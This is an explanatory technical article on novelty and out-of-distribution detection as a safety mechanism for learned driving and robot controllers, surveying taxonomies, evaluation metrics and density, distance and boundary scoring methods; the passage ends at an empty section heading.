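# Novelty detection as a safety mechanism for learned controllers in robots and cars

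## What novelty detection is and where it sits in a control system

Novelty detection means deciding whether an input differs from the data that a model learned from. In robots and self-driving cars, it works as a safety mechanism for a learned controller, also called a policy. The controller is a model, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to recorded data so that it turns sensor input into actions such as steering. It can act badly, and without warning, when its input is unlike anything in those recordings. The novelty detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and a high score makes the machine slow down, stop, hand control to a person or switch to a simpler behaviour.

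DAVE-2, a well-known learned controller from the chip maker Nvidia, is a network that steers a car from camera images. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes its training. Three cameras behind the windshield filmed the road while a human drove, and the car's internal data network supplied the driver's steering command at each moment. Each training example pairs one image with one command, written as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. To teach the network to recover from small errors, the engineers added shifted and rotated views of the road, each with a command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. After training, the network steers using only the centre camera.

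Suppose every drive in the training data took place by day, and the car then meets a dark road. The night image is still a grid of numbers of the right size, so the network processes it as usual and produces a steering angle. Nothing in the output shows that the angle is a guess. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a DAVE-2 network under roughly these conditions by changing the light and weather in a driving simulator. In sunshine, which resembled its training data, the car drove normally. In light rain it no longer followed the centre of the road, and in heavy rain at night it drove off the road. *Fast Recurrent Fully Convolutional Networks for Direct Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2017) reports similar trouble in a real vehicle, where an Nvidia-style network consistently missed the edge of the path at night and steered towards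 flashlights that the testers shone at it.

### Novelty, anomalies and the training distribution

The training data are a finite set of pairs (x, y), here an image and the steering command that went with it. Statisticians treat such a set as a sample from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which also gives probability to similar pairs that the recording car did not collect. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely to have come from this distribution. However, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that the field has no agreed definition of OOD data and that authors often leave their own definition implicit. For example, a set of daytime recordings could represent daytime roads in general or a few roads in one dry summer, and the recordings alone do not show which.

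Older terms overlap with this one. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) defines anomalies as patterns that do not conform to a well-defined notion of normal behaviour, and notes that many writers call them "outliers". It describes novelty detection as the search for previously unobserved patterns, and distinguishes it from anomaly detection because people typically add novel patterns to the model of normal behaviour after detecting them. Snow is a novelty the first time a car drives in it, but should no longer raise an alarm after engineers retrain the system on snowy drives, whereas a fraudulent card payment remains an anomaly however many a bank has seen. Sinha and colleagues warn that just adding new data may not help with extremely rare failures. Recent papers on robots mostly use "OOD" where older ones use "novel", and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance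 of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses it as an umbrella term for novelty, anomaly and outlier detection.

The basic method of novelty detection is to draw a region around normal data and flag whatever falls outside it. Chandola and colleagues explain why this is difficult: a region that includes every possible normal case is very hard to define, its border is rarely sharp, and in many fields what counts as normal keeps changing.

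### Changed appearance and new objects

The move from day to night is the standard example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the distribution of correct outputs given an input, p(y|x), does not. A left-hand bend calls for the same steering angle at midnight as at noon, but the images of it are different. Hodge and colleagues list other causes: a camera that has begun to blur, fog thicker than the designers anticipated, or a car built for American roads and imported to Britain.

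A new kind of object or event poses a different problem from an unfamiliar view of a familiar situation, because the training data may contain no example of the right response. Hodge and colleagues use the term semantic shift when the set of categories or their meaning changes, as when a third class of object appears in a world that the model divides into two. A warehouse robot is in a similar position when it meets a type of obstacle absent from its training. A single input can combine both problems, such as an unknown obstacle at night.

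A detector that uses only the input also cannot catch some changes. In concept shift, p(x) stays the same while p(y|x) changes. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose actuators slowly wear out. The learned model of the drone's motion becomes dangerously inaccurate, though the camera images may look the same as before. They add that methods for detecting unusual inputs generally apply only to covariate shift. A controller can also fail without any shift, on an input that belongs to the training distribution but is so rare that the training data barely contains it.

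### The operational design domain

Car makers specify an automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is designed to function. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from the standards organisation SAE, with a note that the conditions can concern the environment, geography, time of day and features of the road. Standardland's *ODD*, an entry in a vocabulary of standards, gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

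The ODD also matters in regulation. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD in detail, including weather and lighting, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. Under safety guidance from the University of York, a vehicle that leaves its ODD should detect that it has done so, then either return control to a human driver or reach a minimum risk condition.

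The ODD, a written specification, differs from the training distribution, which is whatever the recordings contain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gap with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, whereas a rare European sign is inside it but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. They also describe a sign that the model fails to learn because of how the engineers tuned the training. A novelty score built from the training images alone could well be low for that last sign, even though the model would get it wrong.

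The same distinction applies to the car at night. If its ODD covers only daylight, a dark road is outside it, and a clock or light sensor is enough to detect this. If the ODD includes night driving but the training data contains only ten minutes of it, the system has to compare its inputs with that data instead.

A written ODD is also incomplete. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) separates the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real-world conditions that a system may encounter, which nobody can specify in full. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses "novelty" for data that an ODD fails to exclude because it lists too few parameters. It also describes the opposite kind of error, in which a scaling mistake turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet. The model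 then responds wrongly, and a detector has little evidence of the error because the corrupted input looks like normal take-off data.

### The loop from image to fallback

The novelty detector runs beside the controller, and both receive each camera image. The controller computes a steering angle, and the detector computes a single number, the novelty score. The system sends the controller's command to the wheels unless the score exceeds a threshold, in which case a fallback takes over. The fallback may be a stop, a cautious planner or a human driver. Stocco and Calzana's SelfOracle works this way, but it averages the score over several frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm.

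To protect anyone, the arrangement needs a controller that drives well on familiar input, where nothing interferes with it. The score must rise on inputs that the controller handles badly, which is a stricter requirement than rising on inputs that look strange. It must also rise early. Stocco and Calzana counted an alarm as a success only if it came more than four seconds before the crash. At their simulator's top speed of 30 mph, a car travels over 50 metres in that time. The threshold must be low enough to catch dangerous inputs but high enough that the driver does not learn to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

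The fallback is perhaps the hardest part to get right, since it has to be safe in the very conditions that set off the alarm. A backup planner that relies on the same dark image may be no better than the controller it replaces. Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitors indicate that a learned component is unreliable, and a drone that responds to an alarm by landing must not come down on a busy road with limited sensing. They conclude that engineers should design the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together. The success rates of the detector and the fallback multiply. If the detector catches 76% of dangerous situations in time and the fallback resolves 90% of those (a figure invented for illustration), the mechanism prevents about 68% of the failures.

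### Why the data are one-sided

It is hard to train an ordinary classifier to distinguish images taken just before a failure from images of safe driving, because recorded failures are scarce. Normal driving is easy to record, but crashes are rare, dangerous to stage and unlike one another. *A-Eye* (2022) notes that training data contain few critical or unusual scenes, if any. Stocco and Calzana found no crashes and no cars leaving the road in the public driving recordings from Udacity, an online education company, so they produced failures in a simulator and ended up with 765 labelled episodes.

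They also point out that unexpected conditions are by definition unknown at training time, however much is recorded, and that engineers who had examples of them would use them to train a better controller. There is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on failures in rain to react to smoke. Novelty detection therefore models only normal data, which is plentiful. SelfOracle, for example, was trained on 124,638 images of ordinary laps on three simulated tracks, with no failures among them. Designers use this approach because labelled failures are scarce. Hodge and colleagues observe that detectors trained on labelled examples of both normal and abnormal data tend to do better where such labels exist.

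### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

Testing a novelty detector requires examples of failures, even though training it does not. Stocco and Calzana ran the DAVE-2 controller on their three tracks in night, rain, snow, fog and combinations of these. They then cut the recordings into windows of about three seconds and labelled each window as harmless or as shortly preceding a crash or a departure from the road. The table gives the counts for one of their detectors at two thresholds, which they chose to produce false-alarm rates of 5% and 1% in familiar conditions.

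| | Threshold for 5% | Threshold for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Window before a failure, alarm | 149 | 107 |
| Window before a failure, no alarm | 47 | 89 |
| Harmless window, alarm | 304 | 183 |
| Harmless window, no alarm | 1,970 | 2,959 |
| Detection rate | 76.0% | 54.6% |
| False alarm rate | 13.4% | 5.8% |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of dangerous windows that raised an alarm, which was 149 out of 149 + 47 at the lower threshold. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless windows that raised one, which was 304 out of 304 + 1,970. (The totals for harmless windows differ between the columns because the researchers left out repeated false alarms that directly followed an earlier one.) Other studies compute these rates for novel and familiar inputs instead of dangerous and harmless ones, so the meaning of a figure depends on which pair the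 study used. For example, an alarm on a rainy image that the controller can handle is a correct detection if the study counts novel inputs, but a false alarm if it counts dangerous ones.

Raising the threshold more than halved the false alarm rate, but 42 more failures occurred without an alarm. Both false alarm rates were well above their targets in these windows, which come from altered light and weather. In familiar conditions, the rates met the targets, at 4.2% and 0.3%. Harmless windows also far outnumbered dangerous ones, so even at the lower threshold only about one alarm in three came before a failure.

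Researchers use the AUROC to judge a score without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here a dangerous window) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This detector reached 0.902, yet it missed 24% of the failures at one threshold and 45% at the other. The AUROC measures how well the score ranks inputs, but a car needs an alarm at one particular threshold. Hodge and colleagues therefore advise engineers to state the requirement as a false positive rate at a given true positive rate, which for the lower threshold here would be 13.4% at 76%.

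## How the main reviews classify the methods

Review articles from the past two decades have classified the many methods for computing a novelty score in different ways. The early reviews came from statistics and data mining, and the later ones from deep learning, robotics and safety engineering. Papers on robots use labels from all of these fields, so the same detector can appear under several names.

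### Statistical methods, neural networks and outliers

Markou and Singh (2003) published *Novelty detection: a review* as two articles. The first covers statistical approaches, including Gaussian mixture models, hidden Markov models, clustering and the k-nearest-neighbour method (k-NN), which scores an input by its distance to the most similar training examples. The second covers neural networks. This division groups methods by the type of model they use, which reveals little about what their scores measure. A neural network that estimates how probable an input is belongs in the same article as one that reconstructs the input and measures the error.

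*A Survey of Outlier Detection Methodologies* (Hodge and Austin, 2004) drew on a wider range of computer science and considered outliers of every origin, including mechanical faults, fraud, human error and natural variation. It also sorted methods into three groups by what the designer knows beforehand. The first group searches an unlabelled dataset for points that do not fit, the second learns from labelled examples of both normal and abnormal data, and the third models normal data alone. Most novelty detectors for robots belong to the third group.

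The 2009 survey by Chandola and colleagues sorts the methods into six categories. Four of them (classification, clustering, nearest-neighbour and statistical techniques) come from an earlier survey by Agyemang and colleagues, and the two new ones are information-theoretic and spectral techniques. Chandola and colleagues also state the assumption each category relies on, so that an engineer can judge where its techniques will fail. Nearest-neighbour techniques, for example, assume that normal data points have close neighbours. If the training data include only one drive through a tunnel, the few tunnel images have hardly any close neighbours, and a nearest-neighbour detector may raise an alarm in every tunnel.

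Their survey also separates three types of anomaly. A point anomaly is unusual by itself. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting. For example, a temperature of 35°F is ordinary in winter but strange in summer. A collective anomaly is a group of data points that are ordinary individually but abnormal together. A frozen camera would produce a collective anomaly by sending the same ordinary image repeatedly, and a detector that scores each frame separately would miss it. Chandola and colleagues observe that most applications are concerned with complex anomalies like these, but most research on algorithms has dealt with point anomalies.

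### The five families of 2014

Pimentel and colleagues (2014), in *A review of novelty detection*, covered the decade of machine-learning research that followed the first surveys. They call novelty detection "one-class classification" because the model describes only normal data. They group methods into five families by what the novelty score measures, so a neural network can belong to more than one family. The table gives the assumption behind each family and the main strengths and weaknesses they discuss.

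| Family | Assumption | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Novel inputs fall where the training data have low probability density | Sound mathematical basis; the finished model does not need the whole training set | Poor estimates when there are few examples and many dimensions |
| Distance-based | Normal inputs lie close together and novel ones lie far away | Needs no prior knowledge of the data's distribution | Needs a suitable measure of distance; slow on large sets of high-dimensional data |
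| Reconstruction-based | A model fitted to normal data reproduces normal inputs well and novel ones badly | Flexible, with no assumed distribution | Sensitive to settings that the designer must choose, such as the size of the network |
| Domain-based | Normal inputs lie inside a boundary | Only the training examples nearest the boundary determine its position | Hard to choose the similarity function and the settings that control the boundary's size |
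| Information-theoretic | Novel inputs noticeably change the information content of a dataset | Makes no assumption about the distribution | May react only when the dataset contains many novel inputs |

Even a small colour image of 200 by 66 pixels consists of 39,600 numbers, so a robot with a camera needs to compress its images before using any method that works poorly with many dimensions. Information-theoretic methods are also a poor fit because they are designed to evaluate a collection of data, while a car needs to evaluate each image as it arrives.

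### Deep and shallow methods

By 2020 there were several surveys of deep learning for anomaly detection, but none that connected it properly with the older methods. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, set out to supply the connection. They begin with a definition that fits all the methods. Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of normal data. The anomalies are then the set

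A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ},

where τ is a threshold low enough that normal data rarely fall into the set. In practice nobody knows p⁺ for camera images, and the methods differ in how they get around this.

Ruff and colleagues classify each method by its type of model and its feature map. The main types are one-class classification, probabilistic models and reconstruction models, with purely distance-based methods as a supplement. The feature map turns raw input into the quantities that the model works on. In a shallow method the designer fixes this map in advance, while in a deep method a neural network learns it from data. Each of the three main types has both shallow and deep versions. The older reviews did not classify methods by feature map, so they would have counted a deep version of a boundary method simply as another neural network.

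A detector's features determine which anomalies it can find. Ruff and colleagues distinguish low-level sensory anomalies, such as a cut in the weave of a carpet, from high-level semantic anomalies, such as a dog among pictures of cats. Pixel by pixel, a white cat may be closer to a dog of similar colour than to other cats. In driving, a score based on raw pixels could easily rank a cloud passing over the sun, which alters nearly every pixel, as more novel than a pedestrian in a grey coat on a grey road, who alters few. Learned features may correct this, but Ruff and colleagues call it inherently difficult to find semantic features without labels. They also list changes in lighting, which an outdoor robot meets every day, among the shifts in normal data that can cause problems for these methods.

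### Five problems under one heading

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, classify the problems before they classify the methods. The term "OOD detection" dates from 2017, according to their survey, and grew out of the observation that deep networks confidently assign images of unknown things to known categories. Separate groups of researchers were already working on anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open set recognition. Yang and colleagues bring all five under one heading and tell them apart by asking:

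- whether the detector looks for covariate shift or semantic shift;
- whether the normal data form one class or several;
- whether the system must also classify the normal inputs correctly;
- whether all the data are available at the start, or new inputs arrive after training.

In this scheme, novelty detection looks for semantic shift without having to classify the normal inputs. Open set recognition must both classify known inputs and reject unknown ones. For example, a system trained on six of the ten digits must identify those six and reject the other four. OOD detection usually has the same aim as open set recognition but allows a wider range of tasks and methods. Unlike the others, outlier detection has no separate training set and searches one complete dataset for points that differ from the majority.

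Applied strictly, these definitions would exclude much of what roboticists call novelty detection. A dark road is a covariate shift, so detecting it would count as sensory anomaly detection. Yang and colleagues note that researchers more often use covariate shift to test whether a model generalises, because the correct answers have not changed. Engineers of a self-driving car want the controller to cope with the dark road, but they also need an alarm when it cannot. The scheme is also built around classification, whereas a steering network outputs a continuous range of angles.

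The reviews also disagree about what "novelty" means. For Yang and colleagues, it means a new class. Ruff and colleagues report a different usage, in which a novelty comes from a new region of a changing distribution of normal data. If cats are normal, then a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed of cat is an outlier and a newly created breed is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a follow-up to the survey by Yang and colleagues, associates the subtle differences between the five problems with earlier research.

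Published results also differ in which inputs they count as positive. The anomaly-detection benchmarks that Yang and colleagues describe count normal inputs as positive, so the true positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector accepts. Under this convention, SelfOracle, which has a detection rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 13.4%, would have a true positive rate of 86.6% and a false positive rate of 24%. Its AUROC would stay at 0.902.

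Yang and colleagues introduce methods for OOD detection as classification-based, density-based and distance-based. The next table matches the 2014 families with these groups and with those of Ruff and colleagues. The match is approximate because authors define the groups differently.

| Pimentel and colleagues | Ruff and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, main groups for OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
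| Probabilistic | Probabilistic models | Density-based |
| Distance-based | Distance-based methods | Distance-based |
| Reconstruction-based | Reconstruction models | None of the three |
| Domain-based | One-class classification | No direct counterpart |
| Information-theoretic | No separate group | No separate group |
| No separate family | No separate group | Classification-based |

The main addition, in the last row, is classification-based methods. These take their score from a classifier trained on several known classes, for instance from its confidence in its answer. A model trained on only one class of normal data cannot provide such a score. For a learned controller, the nearest equivalent is to examine its own network for signs of uncertainty.

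### A comparison on ten datasets

Ding and colleagues (2014), in *An experimental evaluation of novelty detection methods*, compared four widely used detectors, each representing a different category, on ten benchmark datasets that varied in size, number of dimensions and difficulty. The k-NN detector was competitive overall with the other three, as measured by area under the curve. This result is useful because k-NN is about the simplest of all the methods and requires hardly any training, but it does not establish that k-NN is the best choice for a robot.

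Static benchmarks give the detector a fixed set of inputs and check whether it scores the novel ones higher than the familiar ones. A common version uses the handwritten digits in MNIST, treating one digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The test doesn't involve a controller, so it cannot show whether a high novelty score goes with bad steering, and a detector that reacts strongly to harmless novelties can still get a perfect result.

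Static tests also do not capture how early an alarm comes or how a moving machine's own actions determine what it sees next. For example, a car that starts to drift towards the verge receives images that no careful driver recorded, but it would avoid them by braking early.

Computing time, which AUROC does not measure, matters particularly for k-NN. A k-NN detector that compared every new frame with all of SelfOracle's training images would make about 1.2 million comparisons per second, assuming ten frames per second. Search indexes and compressed images can reduce this number considerably.

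### Reviews for robots and safety engineers

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) reviews ways for a robot to detect that its perception is failing, and treats novelty detection as one of several. It identifies three trends in the literature. Some monitors learn from past successes and failures, or from earlier visits to the same place. Others look for inconsistencies, such as a car detected in the left camera's image but not in the right one's. The review places out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in the third group, which relies on uncertainty and confidence.

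They then sort the same papers by whether the monitor gets its information from the input, the activity inside the network or the network's output. They also separate explicit monitors, which train on examples of success and failure, from implicit ones, which do not. Hecker and colleagues built an explicit monitor that predicts from the camera image whether conditions are hazardous for a network that sets speed and steering. Richter and Roy's detector for a mobile robot is implicit and uses only the input. It is an autoencoder that compares each image with the training data.

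Of the 35 entries in Rahman and colleagues' table, 20 are implicit, but only six of those rely on the input alone. Some of these six learn to reject difficult inputs, which is a different task from recognising unfamiliar ones, so novelty detection in the narrow sense was a small part of the work on monitoring robots. Earlier reviews could not show this because they compared novelty detectors only with each other. However, the survey mostly covers perception tasks, such as recognising objects and labelling the road, and gives less attention to controllers that turn images directly into actions. Rahman and colleagues conclude that monitoring should cover the whole robot and how its parts interact over time.

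In 2025 Victoria Hodge, who co-wrote the 2004 survey of outliers, and colleagues published a review for safety engineers. They adopt Yang and colleagues' broad definition of OOD detection but sort the methods by the stage of development at which engineers can use them. The stages are specifying the system, collecting data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying and operating it. Within these stages they separate supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised methods and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

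Hodge and colleagues argue that earlier reviews did not focus on safety assurance or on the system's whole life. In most of the robotics literature, a detector operates only while the machine is running. Hodge and colleagues also want engineers to use OOD detection during design, for example as a criterion that software must meet before they accept it. They want it to supply evidence for the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. They include methods that flag an uncertain model or an unsafe output, such as a dangerous plan, as well as those that flag an unusual input.

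For deployment, they also say engineers need an update strategy that specifies the immediate action after an alarm, how to assess the alarm's impact and how to correct the underlying problem. After an alarm in heavy snow, for example, the car could slow down at once, and engineers would later check whether the controller had steered badly and decide whether to retrain it.

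## Scores based on density, distance and boundaries

The probabilistic, distance-based and domain-based methods in the 2014 review by Pimentel and colleagues all treat an input as a point and score it by its position relative to the training data. An input x is a list of d numbers, either the pixels of an image or a shorter list of features computed from it, and the training set contains n such points. With only a few features, the scores are usually reasonable and tend to agree. On raw camera images they can fail badly. For example, some density models have scored pictures of house numbers as more familiar than the photographs used to train them.

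### Density

A density model estimates the probability density p(x) of the training data and uses

S(x) = −log p(x)

as the novelty score, which rises as the input becomes less probable. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994 as a check on the inputs of neural networks. The simplest model is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, for which

S(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + ½ log |Σ| + (d/2) log 2π.

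Only the first term depends on x. The square root of (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x lies from the mean after allowing for the spread of each feature and the correlations between them.

Suppose a detector summarises each camera image by two features, the brightness of its left half and of its right half. Both have mean zero and unit variance, and their correlation is 0.9 because sunshine usually brightens the whole road. At the point (2, 2) both halves are unusually bright. At (2, −2) the left half is bright and the right half is dark. Both points are 2.83 from the mean in a straight line. The squared Mahalanobis distance here is

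(x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19,

which gives 4.21 for the first point and 80 for the second, so the distances are about 2.05 and 8.94. If the features really are Gaussian, about 12% of normal images lie farther out than (2, 2), and practically none lie as far out as (2, −2). A detector that checked each feature separately would treat the two images alike.

A single Gaussian is a poor fit when normal data form several clusters. If the training drives include both open roads and tunnels, the mean falls between the two, at a brightness that the camera rarely recorded, and the model has its highest density there. A Gaussian mixture adds up K Gaussians instead:

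p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K),

where the weights π₁ to π_K sum to 1. The usual fitting algorithm, expectation–maximisation, estimates how likely each training point is to have come from each Gaussian, adjusts the Gaussians accordingly and repeats. The designer has to choose K.

Kernel density estimation avoids that choice by centring a small Gaussian of width h on every training point and taking the average:

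p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²).

The result depends heavily on h. If h is too small, almost every new image looks novel, and if it is too large, the gaps between clusters disappear. The detector also has to store the whole training set, unlike one that uses a Gaussian or a mixture.

None of these models suits raw images. A small colour image might contain 39,600 numbers, so the covariance matrix of a single Gaussian would have about 784 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a hundred thousand video frames.

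### Distance

The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from x to the k-th closest training example,

S(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖.

With k = 1, a single corrupted training image is enough to make similar images look familiar. A larger k guards against this but raises the score in any situation with fewer than k training examples, such as the tunnel the recording car drove through only once.

Ranking inputs by r, the distance from an input x to its kth nearest training point, gives the same order as ranking them by estimated density. The ball of radius r around x contains k of the n training points, so the density there is roughly k divided by the product of n and the ball's volume. In d dimensions, the volume grows as r to the power d, so the estimate of −log p(x) equals d log r plus a constant.

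The Mahalanobis distance takes much less computation because the detector stores only a mean and a covariance matrix. For classifiers, a common version fits one Gaussian to each class and measures the distance to the nearest one. A steering network has no classes, so an engineer would have to fit a single Gaussian or group the training images differently, such as by steering angle.

### Boundaries

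A boundary method only looks for a border around the normal data and does not model how densely the data fill the space inside. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) first maps each input to Φ(x) in a new space with many more dimensions, where a flat surface can separate the training data from the origin. It finds this surface by solving

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training example.

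The vector w sets the orientation of the surface, and the surface's distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. Minimising ½‖w‖² − ρ pushes the surface away from the origin and towards the data. The slack ξᵢ measures how far example i falls on the wrong side, and the middle term penalises it.

The designer sets the parameter ν between 0 and 1. It is an upper limit on the share of training examples outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that are support vectors, the examples that determine where the boundary runs. Both limits follow from the weights αᵢ that the solution gives the training examples. These weights sum to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn), where n is the number of training examples. Every example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so there can be at most νn of them. Support vectors are the examples with non-zero weights, and it takes at least νn of them to reach a sum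 of 1. With ν = 0.01 and SelfOracle's 124,638 training images, at most 1,246 images would be outside the boundary and at least 1,247 would be support vectors. The upper limit applies only to the training set, so it doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate of 1% on the road.

Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Support Vector Machines*, write the novelty score as

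z(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ k(sᵢ, x),

where the sᵢ are the support vectors and k(sᵢ, x) = exp(−‖sᵢ − x‖² / 2σ²) measures how similar x is to each of them. The algorithm never has to compute Φ(x), because this kernel function supplies all the products it needs. The sum also resembles a kernel density estimate. If ν = 1, every training example has the same weight, 1/n, and the two differ only by a constant factor. With a small ν, most weights are zero and the detector can discard most of the training set.

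Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the data in the smallest possible sphere instead. It solves

minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where a is the centre and R is the radius. An input is novel if it falls outside the sphere. With the Gaussian kernel above and C = 1/(νn), SVDD and the one-class SVM produce the same boundary.

Clifton and colleagues think the main drawback of the one-class SVM is that its scores are not probabilities. A score twice as high does not mean that an input is twice as likely to be abnormal, and the designer has to set aside data to choose the threshold. Clifton and colleagues convert the score into a probability without data from real failures. They scatter artificial points evenly through a sphere around the normal data, label those well away from any real example as abnormal and those very close to one as normal, and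 then fit a rising step function from score to probability. They applied the method to an industrial combustion plant and to the vital signs of hospital patients. It would be hard to use on images, because no feasible number of artificial points could fill a sphere in thousands of dimensions.

Much recent research is aimed at making boundary methods work on complex data. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map normal inputs into a small sphere, and newer versions also train the network to produce more distinctive features. In *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, Hussein and Anwar (2025) find consistent improvements across applications, but report that the methods remain sensitive to their settings and adapt poorly when the distribution of normal data changes over time, as it would for a car just from the change of seasons.

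### Information-theoretic scores

One possible information-theoretic score is the change in entropy when an input x joins a dataset D, S(x) = H(D ∪ {x}) − H(D), where H = −Σ p log p is larger when the data are more varied. If D already holds a hundred thousand frames, adding one more hardly changes its entropy, so the score is close to zero. In a related approach, Sabeti and Høst-Madsen treat a sequence as atypical if it can be described in fewer bits with a code made for that sequence alone than with the code that works best for typical data.

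### The failure of deep generative models

By 2018, neural networks could estimate the density of whole images, which seemed to remove the main obstacle to density scores. One type, the normalising flow, is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a code z of the same size. During training the codes come to follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and the density of the image is then

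log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. PixelCNN instead predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities together. Both models compute p(x) exactly, whereas a variational autoencoder only approximates it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They report −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 photographs held out from training averaged 3.464 bits, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so Glow rated the house numbers as more probable by an average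 of about 3,300 bits per image, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10.

The same error occurred with a variational autoencoder and a PixelCNN, and with a flow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five flows did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either. However, the error did not occur in the reverse direction, as a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

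Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry by comparing the spread of pixel values in the two datasets. Suppose a second dataset q has the same mean x₀ as the training data p*. The difference in average log-likelihood is then approximately

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)],

where ∇² log p(x₀) describes how the log density curves around the mean. If it curves downwards, as it does around the peak of a Gaussian, the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. The two datasets have similar means, but the house numbers have less variance in all three colour channels, so Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They proved the effect only for a restricted type of flow and only to this approximation, but a further test supports the explanation. When they made images greyer, which reduces the variance, the likelihood went up.

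This result is worrying for outdoor robots because fog also makes images greyer and lowers their contrast. A density model trained on clear days could therefore rate a foggy road as more familiar than a clear one. The problem would be even worse if a faulty camera sent a single uniform colour, since constant images received the highest likelihoods of all.

### Typical sets

Part of the problem comes from using density to measure what is normal in high dimensions. A standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions is densest at the origin, but its samples almost never fall near there because the region has so little volume. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 10,000 squared values that each average 1, so its distance is close to √10,000 = 100. About 95% of samples lie at distances between 98.6 and 101.4, even though the density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times higher than at radius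 100. The thin shell where the samples fall is the typical set. More generally, the typical set contains inputs for which −log p(x) is close to its average value, the entropy of the distribution.

Nearest-neighbour distance has the same weakness. Two samples from this Gaussian are about 141 apart, while the origin is about 100 from each. A k-NN detector would therefore rate the origin as more familiar than a fresh sample from the training distribution.

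Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. For a batch of M images, their score is

|(1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training set. Using Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. A car that records ten frames a second would fill a batch of ten in one second. But the test assumes that the images are independent, and consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a batch of them provides much less evidence.

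The test failed on other pairs of datasets. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to those in CIFAR-10 but show different things, even with 150 images per batch. When the model had learned from CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the CIFAR photographs had almost exactly the same likelihoods as the faces, so no one-sided or two-sided threshold on likelihood could have separated them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also points out that typical sets are hard to define for distributions more complex than a Gaussian, such as the distribution of images.

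### Likelihood ratios and input complexity

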